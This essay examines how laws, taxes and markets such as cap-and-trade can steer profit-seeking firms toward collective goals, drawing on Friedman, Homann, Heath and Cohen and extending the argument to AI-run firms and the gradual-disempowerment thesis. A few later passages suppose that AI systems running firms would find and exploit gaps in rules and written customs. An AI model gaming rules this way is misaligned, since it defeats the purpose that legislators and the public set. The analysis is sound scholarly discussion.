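# Setting collective goals through market rules when competition and AI run the firms

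## How rules can give competing firms a goal they did not choose

Through the rule-making channel, a society turns its collective choices into laws, taxes and market designs that change what is profitable for firms. A parliament uses it when it bans lead in petrol or taxes tobacco. Defenders of the channel usually concede that a firm facing competitors has to look after its profits, and that a firm that puts another goal first will probably lose out to one that does not. They add that firms can earn profit in many ways, and that voters and legislators decide which of those are open by writing the framework of rules, meaning the constitution, laws, property rights, liability and taxes within which firms compete. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, told companies to seek profit "within the rules of the game" and left taxing and public spending to government. The German philosopher and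 economist Karl Homann (1990), in *Wettbewerb und Moral*, placed morality itself in the framework of rules.

The argument also applies to firms run by AI. Companies already hand work to AI agents, systems that take actions over many steps with little human direction. Some firms may become AI-run, meaning that AI systems would make most operating and strategic decisions, whoever owned the company. If such firms come to dominate, appeals to the conscience of managers will reach fewer people who can act on them. The framework of rules may then be the main way the public can still influence what production is for.

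### Why one firm has little room

Selection by competition is the process by which firms that give up too much profit lose customers and capital and disappear. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian gave a version of this idea that does not depend on what managers want or know. He argued that managers face too much uncertainty to maximise profit, so economists should look at results. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers' motives. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might think their drivers had planned the route.

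Homann quotes the sociologist Max Weber to the same effect: a manufacturer who keeps acting against the norms of the market goes out of business as surely as a worker who refuses to adapt loses his job. Competition can also spread bad conduct. According to the *Expert Assessment* (2025) of AI's systemic environmental risks, an AI company that shifts environmental costs onto others lowers its own expenses, which puts pressure on its rivals to copy it.

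Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has described itself as being in this position. Its earlier safety policy committed it to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, noted that the company had dropped its commitment to pause but had not lowered any existing safeguard. Anthropic has an interest in how its reasons for loosening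 a promise are seen, but the change is still what the theory of selection would lead one to expect.

Weber's claim is probably too strong. Alchian required only that a firm do better than its actual competitors, so a firm that falls well short of maximum profit can survive if its competitors do worse. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, reviewed half a century of attempts to model the idea formally. In some of the models profit maximisers take over, for instance when prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology. When prices depend on how the firms themselves fare, the process may not settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. In a model by Dutta and Radner, firms that maximise the expected value of dividends keep so little money in reserve that a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. These results weaken the link between survival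 and *maximum* profit, but they give no reason to think that a firm can survive making losses year after year for a good cause.

Firms also sometimes seem to be rewarded for restraint. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a mechanism that could produce such rewards. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. But one morning's share price, for a company near the front of its field, is weak evidence about how much restraint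 a mid-ranked firm could sustain. In the same essay, Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for binding law.

So a lone firm does have some room for other aims, contrary to the strict premise, but that room shrinks as the cost of pursuing them grows and as rivals catch up. The strict premise is still worth granting for the sake of argument, because it is the hardest case for anyone who wants the economy to serve a goal that firms did not choose.

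### The objective and the rules

Even if every firm pursues only profit, that tells us little about what firms will do. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, defined entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious at adding to their own wealth, power and prestige. He proposed that their goals stay much the same from one era to the next, while the rules that decide which activities are rewarded change dramatically. In his account, rich Romans had no qualms about getting richer, but they did so through land, moneylending and the spoils of office. Custom attached disgrace to trade and industry, and former slaves ran much of Rome's commerce. Baumol admitted that such cases "hardly 'prove'" his proposition. His history also supports the claim that rules steer ambition better than it supports the claim that a public can choose the rules, since Romans did not vote to make commerce shameful.

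Alchian's example of travellers shows the same effect through selection. If the petrol is moved to a different road, drivers stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route. Alchian applied this to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour for each machine now have lower costs and a better chance of lasting, so the average firm eventually uses less labour. An economist could therefore predict the broad effect of a tax or a minimum wage without knowing how managers think. By the same reasoning, the prediction should hold if the manager is an AI system, provided that firms differ enough for competition to select among them.

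### Four instruments

Governments have several ways to change what firms must do to survive. The bluntest is a prohibition or, more mildly, a standard that firms must meet before they may sell. On 12 June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. The Institute for Law & AI explained that in practice this forced the company to withdraw public access altogether. A standard that covers a whole class of firms fits the theory better than an order to one firm, because no rival gains by ignoring it. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) lists similar duties in New York and the European Union.

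Taxes and subsidies change the price of conduct without banning it, so drinks companies could cut sugar in response to a tax without caring about obesity. Britain announced a levy on sugary soft drinks in 2016 and began to charge manufacturers and importers in April 2018. Drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres were exempt. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* reports that makers reformulated about 65% of the drinks above that threshold to fall below it between 2015 and 2019, and that average sugar in the drinks concerned fell by 47% between 2015 and 2024. The government was assessing its own policy, and sugar might have fallen somewhat without the tax. But the independent Institute for Fiscal Studies also found a sizeable effect, a cut of around 18 kilocalories per person per day.

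Public purchasing adds the state as a customer. If the state offers to pay for something that private buyers would not pay enough for, firms that want the money will try to supply it. Baumol mentions a similar method, the prize. In the eighteenth century, John Harrison built the ship's chronometer, which let sailors find their longitude, and a large government reward motivated him more than commercial sales did. The state in effect bought a result without specifying how to reach it.

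The last and least familiar instrument is a market created by the legislature. Under cap-and-trade, a law limits total pollution and lets firms buy and sell permits to pollute within that limit. The European Union has run such a market for carbon dioxide since 2005, and economists have tried to measure its effects on emissions and firms.

### Two firms and a cap

Firms A and B make the same product and each emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant. A can cut its emissions for €10 a tonne, B for €30. B's owners care about the air, so B spends €1,500 to cut 50 tonnes. A, which spends nothing, can charge less than B and takes some of B's customers, so A may well emit more than before.

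Now a legislature caps total emissions at 100 tonnes and gives each firm 50 permits of one tonne. If the firms could not trade, each would have to cut 50 tonnes, A for €500 and B for €1,500, which makes €2,000. But a permit is worth up to €30 to B, since it saves B a tonne of cutting, and A can free one up for €10. Any price in between suits both. A therefore cuts all 100 of its tonnes for €1,000 and sells its 50 permits to B, which goes on emitting 100 tonnes. At a price of €20, B pays A €1,000 and the costs fall out like this:

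| Arrangement | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost | Emissions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, nobody cuts | €0 | €0 | €0 | 200 tonnes |
| B alone cuts 50 tonnes | €0 | €1,500 | €1,500 | 150 tonnes at best |
| Each firm must cut 50 tonnes | €500 | €1,500 | €2,000 | 100 tonnes |
| Cap of 100 tonnes, permits trade at €20 | €0 | €1,000 | €1,000 | 100 tonnes |

Both firms still maximise profit, and neither has to know or care why the legislature set the limit at 100 tonnes. The legislature does not have to know what either firm's cuts cost, as it would if it used a tax to reach the same limit. A charge of €20 a tonne would also bring emissions to 100 tonnes, because A would cut and B would pay, but a charge of €8 would change nothing and one of €35 would lead both firms to cut their emissions to zero.

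The legislature made a second choice when it handed out the permits. Had it given all 100 to B, A would have had to cut everything at its own expense and B would have paid nothing. Total cost and total emissions would have stayed the same. Who bears the cost is thus a political decision too, and firms have every reason to lobby over it. (In real industries each further tonne usually costs more to cut than the one before, so both firms would normally cut something, up to the point where the last tonne costs them the same.)

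### The argument in steps

The reasoning so far comes to this:

1. Firms that give up too much profit lose customers and capital to their rivals and in time disappear.
2. A firm on its own therefore cannot carry for long a large cost that its rivals avoid, however good the purpose.
3. Which conduct earns a profit depends on the framework of rules.
4. A political community can change that framework for all the competing firms at once.
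5. When it does, conduct shifts towards whatever now pays, either because managers adjust or because firms that suit the new rules outlast the others.
6. So a political community can choose a goal that competing firms will serve while each of them goes on seeking profit.

In this argument, harsh competition explains both why good intentions inside one firm achieve little and why a change in the rules spreads through an industry. If Blume and Easley are right that market selection is uneven, both effects should be weaker. Firms would have some freedom to do good at their own expense, and some freedom to carry on as before despite a tax.

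The fourth step is the easiest to challenge. It assumes that the political community stands outside the competition and is free to set its terms. The argument holds only if four conditions are met, and AI and international rivalry make all of them harder to meet.

The public has to be able to decide what the rules are. In the soft drinks case that Holland (2025) describes in *UK's sugar tax expanded to include milk-based drinks*, the threshold was set through ordinary politics. The government proposed in April 2025 to lower it to 4 grams, and in November it settled on 4.5. The public may have less control over AI policy. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that governments had moved slowly and had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety, and in November Amodei offered lawmakers his own five principles for legislation. After an earlier essay by Amodei, the critic Dave Karpf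 (2026) had already asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf accepts that regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, but he worries about who writes it. A legislature that adopts a leading firm's draft has chosen the rules only if it could have written different ones.

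The rule has to change what is profitable. Britain's extended levy will cover a further 12% of soft drinks sold by volume, but the Institute for Fiscal Studies expects it to have an extremely small effect on sugar consumption. The original threshold also left a gap, because the tax gave a company whose drink contained 4.9 grams of sugar no reason to go lower. AI systems that search persistently for the cheapest way to comply may find such gaps sooner than human managers would.

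Foreign competition can undermine the rule. If a firm C operates in a country with no cap, B is again paying €1,000 that a rival does not. Production may also move abroad. According to the *Expert Assessment*, as the resources behind AI grow scarcer, companies face increasing pressure to shift extraction and processing to regions with weaker environmental protection. Anthropic's policy calls on countries to harmonise their regulation to avoid this kind of race to the bottom. Foreign competition can also keep a rule from being passed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, urged a committee of the US Congress to replace the growing number of state AI laws with a single national framework, and gave geopolitical competitiveness as one of his reasons.

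Finally, the rule-maker must be able to see what firms do and enforce the rule. If permits trade at €20 and inspectors catch one hidden tonne in ten, cheating pays unless the fine exceeds €200 a tonne. Homann observed that where detection is unlikely, competition pushes firms to behave worse than the law requires, because honest firms bear a cost that cheats avoid. AI makes inspection harder, since inspectors must understand systems that even the developers only partly understand. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposed American framework that would make developers submit new models to CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the centre had the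 staff and tools to keep pace with every new frontier model.

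## Philosophical arguments for placing collective goals in the rules

Even if changing the rules is the surest way to change what firms do, firms may still have moral duties beyond following them. Many people think a decent manager should do more than the law requires, so a theory that places morality in legislation looks to them like an excuse for managers. Homann expected this reaction to his 1990 essay and spent much of its second half on what firms owe when the rules are bad.

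### Homann's argument

Homann begins with a conflict between moral teaching and economics. Moral teaching asks people, at least some of the time, to put the interests of others ahead of their own. Economists answer that anyone who keeps doing so will be driven out of the market, like Weber's manufacturer. But Weber wrote that a person is born into the capitalist order and cannot alter it, at least as an individual, which leaves open whether people could alter it together.

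The conflict gets worse over time because competition lowers moral standards. Homann takes this idea from the German economist Goetz Briefs, who called it *Grenzmoral*, or marginal morality. On this view, the firms with the lowest moral standards survive in the long run, since higher standards cost money whenever morality and profit conflict. Suppose ten haulage companies all give their drivers proper rest. If one stops doing so and cuts its prices, the other nine lose orders until they copy it, and then any of the ten can lower its standards further. Homann admits in a footnote that trust and the old ideal of the honourable merchant slow this decline in real markets. He thinks they cannot stop it in the long run, but he gives little argument for that, and if market selection is as uneven as Blume and Easley found, the decline could take a very long time.

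Homann rejects three earlier responses. Marx wanted to abolish competition. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek kept competition and, on Homann's reading, gave up the social aims because he expected everyone to gain from an efficient market eventually. Other writers look for a compromise in which large firms with few rivals spend part of their profits on good works. Homann objects that this compromise makes morality depend on competition failing, so anyone who wanted more morality would have to want more market power. A leading AI company's ability to show restraint today also depends largely on market power.

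Homann's solution separates the motive of economic activity from its social purpose, a distinction he borrows from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. The motive is self-interest, and the purpose is to make everyone better off, especially the poor in Adam Smith's view. Self-interest serves this purpose only within a suitable framework of rules, which the market cannot supply itself. Market outcomes depend on what people owned and could do at the start, and trade cannot settle who should have started with what. A society that dislikes the results should therefore change the conditions under which people enter competition, for instance through property rights or publicly funded education that lets everyone take part in the market, and then leave the competitive process alone.

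Homann argues against correcting bad results one at a time. He grants that an exception to a general rule can nearly always produce a better outcome in the case at hand, but people invest and plan because they can rely on rules, and enough exceptions destroy that reliance. Exceptions are also politically attractive, because the gains from competition are spread thinly over everyone while its losses are concentrated in particular towns and trades. In one of his examples, subsidies to keep the Rheinhausen steelworks going got favourable media coverage and gave every other struggling industry a claim to the same treatment. He thinks people can be asked to accept such losses only if there is a limit to how far they can fall and the same groups do not always bear the burden.

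### A public good that a few can destroy

Homann argues that good people cannot build the framework of rules by behaving well, because the framework is a public good, meaning that nobody can be shut out of its benefits once it exists, as with clean air or national defence. A firm that cheats benefits from the framework both as a buyer and as a seller. In a secret cartel, for example, it buys supplies at low prices because its suppliers compete, and sells its own products at high prices because it does not. Every firm would like to be in that position, but if they all try, the market order collapses.

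Competing firms can face a prisoner's dilemma. Police question two accomplices separately and offer each immunity for testifying against the other. Each does better by testifying, so both do, and both get the heavy sentence they hoped to avoid. One honest firm cannot rescue a market, just as one silent prisoner cannot rescue the pair. But a few cheats can wreck an order that everyone else respects, because the others see them profit and start to cheat in self-defence. The solution is a collective decision, usually made through politics and the state, with penalties so that those who comply need not fear that others will exploit them.

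Homann adds that once the framework of rules exists, the state deliberately puts firms back into a prisoner's dilemma. It sets up a cartel office to stop them from agreeing on prices, because each firm's inability to trust its rivals keeps prices low. People therefore have to cooperate in writing the rules and compete under them. Homann thinks much of the moral confusion about business comes from mixing up these two levels.

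He derives two duties that hold even in theory. Nobody may use their power to undermine the order, whether by forming cartels or extracting subsidies. And everyone should declare publicly that they want the order, promise to keep it if others do, and work for it politically in parties, associations or unions.

Homann does not fully address the fact that writing good laws is also a public good. A person who spends evenings at party meetings bears the whole burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit, so if self-interest keeps people from volunteering to serve collective goals in the market, it should keep them out of politics as well. Homann can answer only by asking people to take part because they ought to. This is consistent with his view that individual morality remains indispensable, but it means his theory still depends on people acting from moral motives, now when they vote and help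 make laws rather than when they do business.

### What firms owe when the rules fall short

In real economies the framework of rules has gaps. Homann argues that individual morality is a stopgap for exactly those places where the market and its rules do not work, and that it should aim to make itself unnecessary. In one typical situation, the law doesn't cover an issue because legislators overlooked it or technology has moved on. His example in 1990 was genetic engineering, where he thought the law could lag behind by years or decades. In another, a law exists but catching or punishing offenders costs too much. In both situations he asks firms to apply moral standards on their own account, as far as they can.

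The qualification "as far as they can" matters because no one can require a firm to ruin itself, and Homann does not expect compliance to last if the reward for misconduct is too high. In his example, a firm bidding to build a plant in Brazil may leave out expensive environmental equipment if its competitors do, since including it would lose the contract. But the firm must also press the government to require such equipment from all bidders, in this tender or future ones. On Homann's premises, refusing to build the plant would not reduce pollution, because a competitor would build the same one. Many readers will still be uncomfortable that the firm builds a polluting plant and only lobbies for better rules.

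Homann asks a little more of firms when acting morally costs them little. A firm can take a modest moral step first and watch how its rivals respond. If they follow, the firm should go further, but if they exploit the step, it should return at once to ordinary competition. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat. Homann thinks trades and professions may have acquired some of their customs this way, though he notes that researchers dispute how widely the strategy can work.

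A manager sometimes has to decide now whether to dismiss workers who will not find other jobs in the region for years. A change in the law would come too late to help, so the manager has to rely on conscience. Homann calls this the father confessor's perspective and accepts it as legitimate. He objects only when people treat it as an answer to how a society can make its economy serve moral ends. Used that way, it leaves the rules unchanged and encourages cheap substitutes, such as donations by a dominant company, which cost it less than the entry of new competitors would.

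### The executive as tax collector

Friedman's argument concerns what an executive has a right to do, whereas Homann's concerns what a firm can afford, so Friedman's would hold even for a firm with no competitors. An executive works for the owners, who usually want as much money as possible. If the executive cuts pollution beyond what the law and the company's interest require, or holds down prices to fight inflation, the money comes from shareholders through lower returns, from customers through higher prices or from employees through lower wages. The executive is then in effect taxing these people and deciding how to spend the proceeds.

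Friedman argues that taxing and spending are functions of government, and that constitutions control them through elections, courts and a separation of powers. The socially minded executive is "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist", yet shareholders picked this person to run a business. If society wants executives to act as public officials, he says, it should choose them politically. He replies to people who find politics too slow for urgent problems that they have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and now want to get by undemocratic means what they could not get democratically. He accepts that owners may spend their own money as they like, and that a group of them may set up a hospital or a school without seeking profit.

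This is a powerful defence of setting collective goals through rules, because it makes the legislature the proper place to set them as well as the effective one. But people also suffer harms they never voted for when executives do nothing. If a factory lawfully dumps waste into a river, the waste damages the health of people downstream, who did not elect the factory's managers. Friedman would have to reply that the legislature could have forbidden the dumping and did not. That reply works when the legislature has considered the matter, but it is much weaker when the dumping is new or the company lobbied to keep it legal.

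Friedman would not have welcomed placing many collective goals in the rules. He preferred markets, where each person agrees to each deal, to politics, where the outvoted must conform, and he accepted political decisions only where he thought them unavoidable. His "basic rules of the society" include not only law but also rules "embodied in ethical custom", which people leave out when they cite him for the view that anything legal is permissible.

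### Heath and the failures the law has missed

The philosopher Joseph Heath starts from the weakest point in Friedman's argument. *Ethics for Capitalists* (Heath 2023) holds that the pursuit of profit must be consistent with the purpose of market institutions, which is to produce and allocate goods efficiently. Heath means Pareto efficiency, where nobody could gain without someone else losing. Economists have proved that competitive markets reach such outcomes when people pursue their own interests, given some severe assumptions: no firm has market power, everyone has the information they need, and no one imposes costs on outsiders. Heath argues that this theorem entitles firms to seek profit. Where an assumption fails, they lose that entitlement, and a firm that profits from the failure is abusing it.

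Heath's motto is therefore that firms must not exploit market failures, including those the law has missed. He regards law as a blunt instrument, since regulators often lack information and enforcement can cost more than it saves. His earlier book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), compares the duties that go beyond the law to sportsmanship. A petrol station owner need not consider how the station across the road will feel about a price cut, just as a football team need not feel sorry about scoring. But firms should not cheat, game the rules or lobby against regulations meant to correct market failures. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in his review *Joseph Heath, Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, called Heath's account perhaps the only good general theory of business ethics.

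The three writers differ most clearly on lobbying. Friedman does not explicitly object to a company spending money to weaken the rules, unless ethical custom forbids it. Homann rules out lobbying for privileges and asks firms to lobby for better rules that also bind their rivals. Heath forbids firms to resist good rules. If the public is to choose the rules, it matters a great deal which of these norms companies follow.

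Competition threatens a firm that follows Heath's duties just as it threatened Weber's manufacturer. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue 2022) quotes Heath's admission that a real firm that began to respect the constraints alone "would be quickly eliminated from the marketplace". Heath holds that a firm that breaks the duty still does wrong, though it may have an excuse. Homann eventually took the opposite view. In a paper in *Moralische Voraussetzungen und Grenzen wirtschaftlichen Handelns* ("moral preconditions and limits of economic action", Streeck and Beckert 2007), he argues that "ought" implies "can", so a norm is valid only once people can follow it without systematic loss. If Heath is right, a company that lawfully exploits a gap in the rules owes its victims something, whereas on Homann's view the fault lies in the situation and all anyone owes is help in changing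 it.

Endörfer and Larue object that firms often cannot know what Heath's duty requires. If a firm's waste flows past its own customers, the efficient amount of pollution may well be above zero, because customers might accept some of it in return for a cheaper product. To find the right amount, the firm would need to know what every customer would pay for cleaner water, and no market price provides that information. They add that even perfectly efficient markets can do terrible harm. In their example, a grower of red apples starves when buyers come to prefer blue ones, although no market has failed. They would replace the general duty with a narrower one, which is less elegant but which a manager could follow. It requires firms to make mutually beneficial deals, and forbids them to discriminate or to exploit market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm.

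### Do rules set goals or only limits?

Hayek would have denied that a market can have a collective goal. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he distinguished an organisation, which has purposes, from the spontaneous order of a market, in which strangers cooperate without agreeing on what matters most. The general rules of a market serve no common hierarchy of ends, just as the rules of the road help all drivers without setting their destinations. On this view, a legislature that uses rules to reach a chosen result is directing people rather than making general rules.

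The objection is strong against using legislation to let voters decide what the whole economy is for, because that would require a full ranking of goods, and modern societies do not agree on one. But most laws that set collective goals are more modest. A cap on a pollutant limits one quantity and leaves other decisions to firms. Voters who support the cap need to agree only that they want less of that pollutant at roughly that cost, and they may have different reasons for wanting it.

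Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* that bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours are compatible with competition, so long as they apply to everyone and the benefits exceed the costs. If such rules are allowed, a legislature can use a cap to pursue a goal, while firms face it as a limit. His remaining point is that each such rule reflects a judgement about what is worth sacrificing for what, so a legislature that adds hundreds of them will eventually find that they conflict and have to rank its aims. Homann similarly warns that exceptions erode general rules. Unlike Hayek, however, he refused to rest the moral case for markets on the freedom people exercise in buying and selling, because that makes a person's freedom depend on purchasing power.

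By 2006 Homann was arguing that the only rules worth pursuing are those that leave everyone better off, since losers will block the rest in a society where many groups hold a veto. Democracy, social insurance and workers' say in company decisions all began as moral demands, he says, and lasted because institutions made them economically productive. He measures gains against the realistic alternative, so a pay cut can count as an improvement for workers whose plant would otherwise close. The sociologist Johannes Berger, replying at the colloquium whose proceedings Streeck and Beckert edited, objected that a grossly unequal society can pass the same test, because any transfer to the poor makes the rich worse off. Berger is right that the test is too narrow as an account of moral progress. A pollution cap makes a high-cost firm worse off, and a legislature that waited for the firm's consent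 would give it a veto over the public's choice.

### Just rules without a matching ethos

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued against John Rawls that justice depends on more than institutions. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Defenders of high pay say that it makes talented people work harder and that the extra output helps the poor. Cohen replied that if talented people believed in Rawls's principle, as they claim to, they would work just as hard for less, and the inequality would no longer be necessary. He concluded that a just society needs both just rules and an ethos, a shared sense of fairness that shapes people's daily choices.

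Cohen was writing about citizens, but his argument also applies to firms. A company that supports a climate law and then charges the government as much as it can for clean equipment makes the goal more expensive than necessary. Homann would reply that asking for restraint means asking decent people to let others exploit them, and that rules exist to protect them from this. But competition excuses people only to the extent that it constrains them, so his reply works for a haulage company with thin margins but not for a company with large profits and few rivals, or for Cohen's talented professional, who could accept lower pay and still live very comfortably.

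Heath gives a different answer to Cohen's example of a camping trip on which friends share everything. He suggests that the gains from markets may be so large that the campers would gladly give up control over who gets what. Endörfer and Larue point out that they might not. Whether they would is partly an empirical question about how large the gains are and who receives them.

There is some evidence that an ethos exists and matters. Berger cites experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which people repaid strangers' kindness and punished their unkindness, at a cost to themselves and with no prospect of reward. Laboratory games with small stakes do not show how boards behave. In the same volume, the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck gives an example from business. The head of Germany's chambers of commerce urged member companies to respond to slow reform by moving production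 abroad. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder attacked this as unpatriotic, and the official quickly pointed out that his own company had just made a large investment in Germany. Streeck notes that the official could have quoted Friedman and replied that profit has no fatherland. Streeck allows that he may only have been protecting his reputation, but even then the public's ethos constrained him.

### The letter and the purpose

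Rules are always incomplete, because no legislature foresees every case and every threshold leaves firms room to settle just below it, as the British drinks levy did. A firm can therefore obey the letter of the law and defeat its purpose. Berger goes further and says that under any set of rules at least one participant would gain by breaking them. Taken literally that is too strong, since a large and certain enough fine removes the gain, but it is probably true of the rules that real states can afford to enforce. Berger sensibly concludes that Smith's invisible hand has always relied on most people keeping the rules as a matter of course.

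Part of the reply is to design better rules. A cap on total emissions leaves fewer gaps than a list of forbidden machines because it limits the harm itself. Many tax codes contain general clauses against avoidance, which let courts look past the form of a transaction to its purpose. Homann would add that legislators should work to close each gap firms discover, so that conscience has to cover it only until the law catches up. These measures help, but they also depend on things that rules cannot specify. A cap needs honest measurement, and a general clause needs judges and officials with a sense of what the law was for. How long a gap stays open depends on how quickly legislators notice it compared with how quickly firms find the next one.

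### Firms with no ethos beyond their instructions

Homann, Friedman and Cohen all had in mind companies staffed by people. None of them discusses firms run by AI systems that give weight only to what their instructions mention, so the following discussion of that case is inferred from their arguments.

Hayek's objection would change little if AI ran the firms, because whether citizens share a ranking of ends does not depend on firms' motives. Cohen's objection would become much stronger. Friedman noted that an executive is also a private person with a conscience, who may refuse to work for certain companies or resign. Regulators benefit from this constantly, because engineers refuse to sign off on things and clerks call to report problems. A firm without such people would lose that check, and an accusation of disloyalty to the country would embarrass nobody inside it. Developers could try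 to build a substitute for an ethos into their systems. But they would be choosing it under competition, so Briefs's mechanism would apply to them, since customers who want the most profitable agent may prefer the one with the fewest scruples.

Gaps in the rules would probably cause the most trouble. When Friedman told managers to respect ethical custom, he could assume that they had learned it growing up. For an AI system, someone has to write the custom down or train it in, and a written custom has gaps, as a law does, which a persistent system may find just as quickly. Plain lawbreaking might become rarer, though, because a system firmly instructed to obey the law has no greed or resentment of its own to override the instruction, and it may leave better records than a person would. An AI system might also ease the problem that Endörfer and Larue raise, since it could estimate harm to people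 downstream better than any manager. Researchers have begun to test in simulated markets whether AI agents follow rules.

Homann's framework depends on citizens and officials who take part in politics out of conviction. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by a group of AI researchers, raises the possibility that institutions will need such people less and less, in which case the state would lose its ethos along with the firm.

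### How far argument can go

Homann distinguished a theoretical level, on which he wanted to show that competition and morality can coexist, from a practical one, on which people act under actual laws. He largely succeeds on the theoretical level, since the idea of profit-seeking firms is compatible with a society getting what it collectively wants from them. Friedman adds a reason to prefer elected lawmakers to well-meaning executives, provided the lawmakers are actually free to act.

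That proviso is an empirical claim, as is most of what Homann says about competition. Berger argued in 2006 that Homann's claim that morality loses when it conflicts with economic constraints is an empirical hypothesis, and that Homann had only illustrated it. Berger also doubted that anyone could count the cases, because observers would disagree about which ones involved moral behavior. For example, an employer who pays more than the market wage may be generous or may simply want a loyal workforce.

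The Brazilian tender case depends on facts of the same kind. Homann excuses the firm that builds the dirty plant because it also asks the government for a stricter rule. This excuse holds only if such firms do ask, and if a government that wants the plant built is able to agree.

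## The argument that AI weakens the public's hold on the state

A government that can write stricter rules may still have no reason to write the ones its citizens want. Rule-making serves the public only while the public has some hold, such as elections, on the people who make the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments also heed citizens because they depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers, and that this dependence may do more than elections to make governments serve the public. AI could supply all three. A country might then keep its parliament and courts while ordinary people lost the power to get anything from them.

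The paper has six authors, including the computer scientists David Duvenaud and David Krueger, and it covers culture and the economy as well as the state. It makes an argument and contains no new data. Kulveit and colleagues presented the conference version in 2025 as a position paper.

### What governments have needed people for

Much of the history behind the claim comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to make concessions to the people who supplied money and men for their wars. Kulveit and colleagues extend this to modern states. A country that competes economically needs educated workers, and one that fights with a mass army needs soldiers who think it worth defending, so governments built schools and widened political rights. Tax collection also depends on most people paying without the police having to make them. Autocrats need people too, at least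 to staff the secret police, and a guard can look away or refuse an order.

The history is more complicated than this, because the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom the paper cites on schooling, found that after violent internal conflict states often expanded primary schools to teach obedience. Those governments still needed their people, but for their compliance. Such dependence gives people some leverage, and they gain more from it if they can organise.

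AI would loosen these ties. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from the profits they generate, so a government that neglected its schools would lose little income. With automated police and weapons, a government would not risk turning its own forces against it by angering their families or home towns, and with enough surveillance it could stop a protest before it grew. Legislators might come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. People would still vote, but their votes would have less and less influence on what the state did.

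The public could lose its hold on the state without anyone planning it. Governments would hand over work to AI because it was cheaper, and because a country that kept humans in charge of defence or economic planning would fear falling behind one that did not. Homann described the same competitive pressure among firms, but here it acts on the governments that were supposed to stand above it.

### The shifted burden

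The rule-making channel uses the state to correct the economy. Kulveit and colleagues object that this can make things worse by making everything depend on the state. In their example of redistribution, AI takes over most paid work, and the government taxes the AI firms and pays everyone an income. People can afford food and rent, but they now live on government payments instead of funding the government through their taxes. The economy serves them only as long as the state chooses to make it do so, and the state has gained economic leverage over its voters.

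Suppose a government raises €100 billion a year, €80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If a tenth of the workers emigrate, it loses about €8 billion, so it has good reason to keep them content. After automation, AI firms pay €90 billion of the €100 billion, and most citizens live on a state income. If a tenth of the citizens then leave, the government loses perhaps €1 billion in tax but saves far more than that in payments, so their departure leaves it better off.

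In February 2025, Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* used this argument to criticise how people respond to the problem. Kulveit thinks they move the hard part around, like a swindler in a shell game who moves a pea between cups so that it is never under the one the player picks. When asked how humans will keep any influence once their labour is worth little, they answer that the state will tax and regulate. When asked what will keep the state working for humans, they point to voters and public opinion. If told that AI systems may shape most of what voters read, they point back to people's wealth or legal rights. Each answer sounds reasonable because it assumes that the other parts of society still work for humans.

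The charge is fair against anyone who relies on the state without explaining what keeps it responsive, as the six-step argument for the rule-making channel does at its fourth step. But shifting the burden to the state does harm only if the state is too weak to carry it. To show that it would be, Kulveit has to show that AI weakens the state at about the same time as it weakens workers. The paper gives reasons to expect this, such as rivalry between states and companies' long record of lobbying against the public interest, with tobacco as the standard case. These are reasons to worry, but they don't establish how fast or how far the state would weaken.

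### Taxation by force and votes without jobs

A cruder version of the worry is about companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed taxing capital and sharing the proceeds with everybody. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that this would leave the public relying on the owners' kindness, because people who didn't control the AI would have no leverage over those who did. Strikes, for example, would achieve nothing once no employer wanted the labour.

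This argument misdescribes taxation. Companies pay tax because the state can seize their assets and prosecute their directors, not because they care about their customers. People who lose their jobs also keep an equal vote. If governments listened to people because of their economic usefulness, retired people should do badly, since they do little paid work. Yet they do rather well, and pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich democracies.

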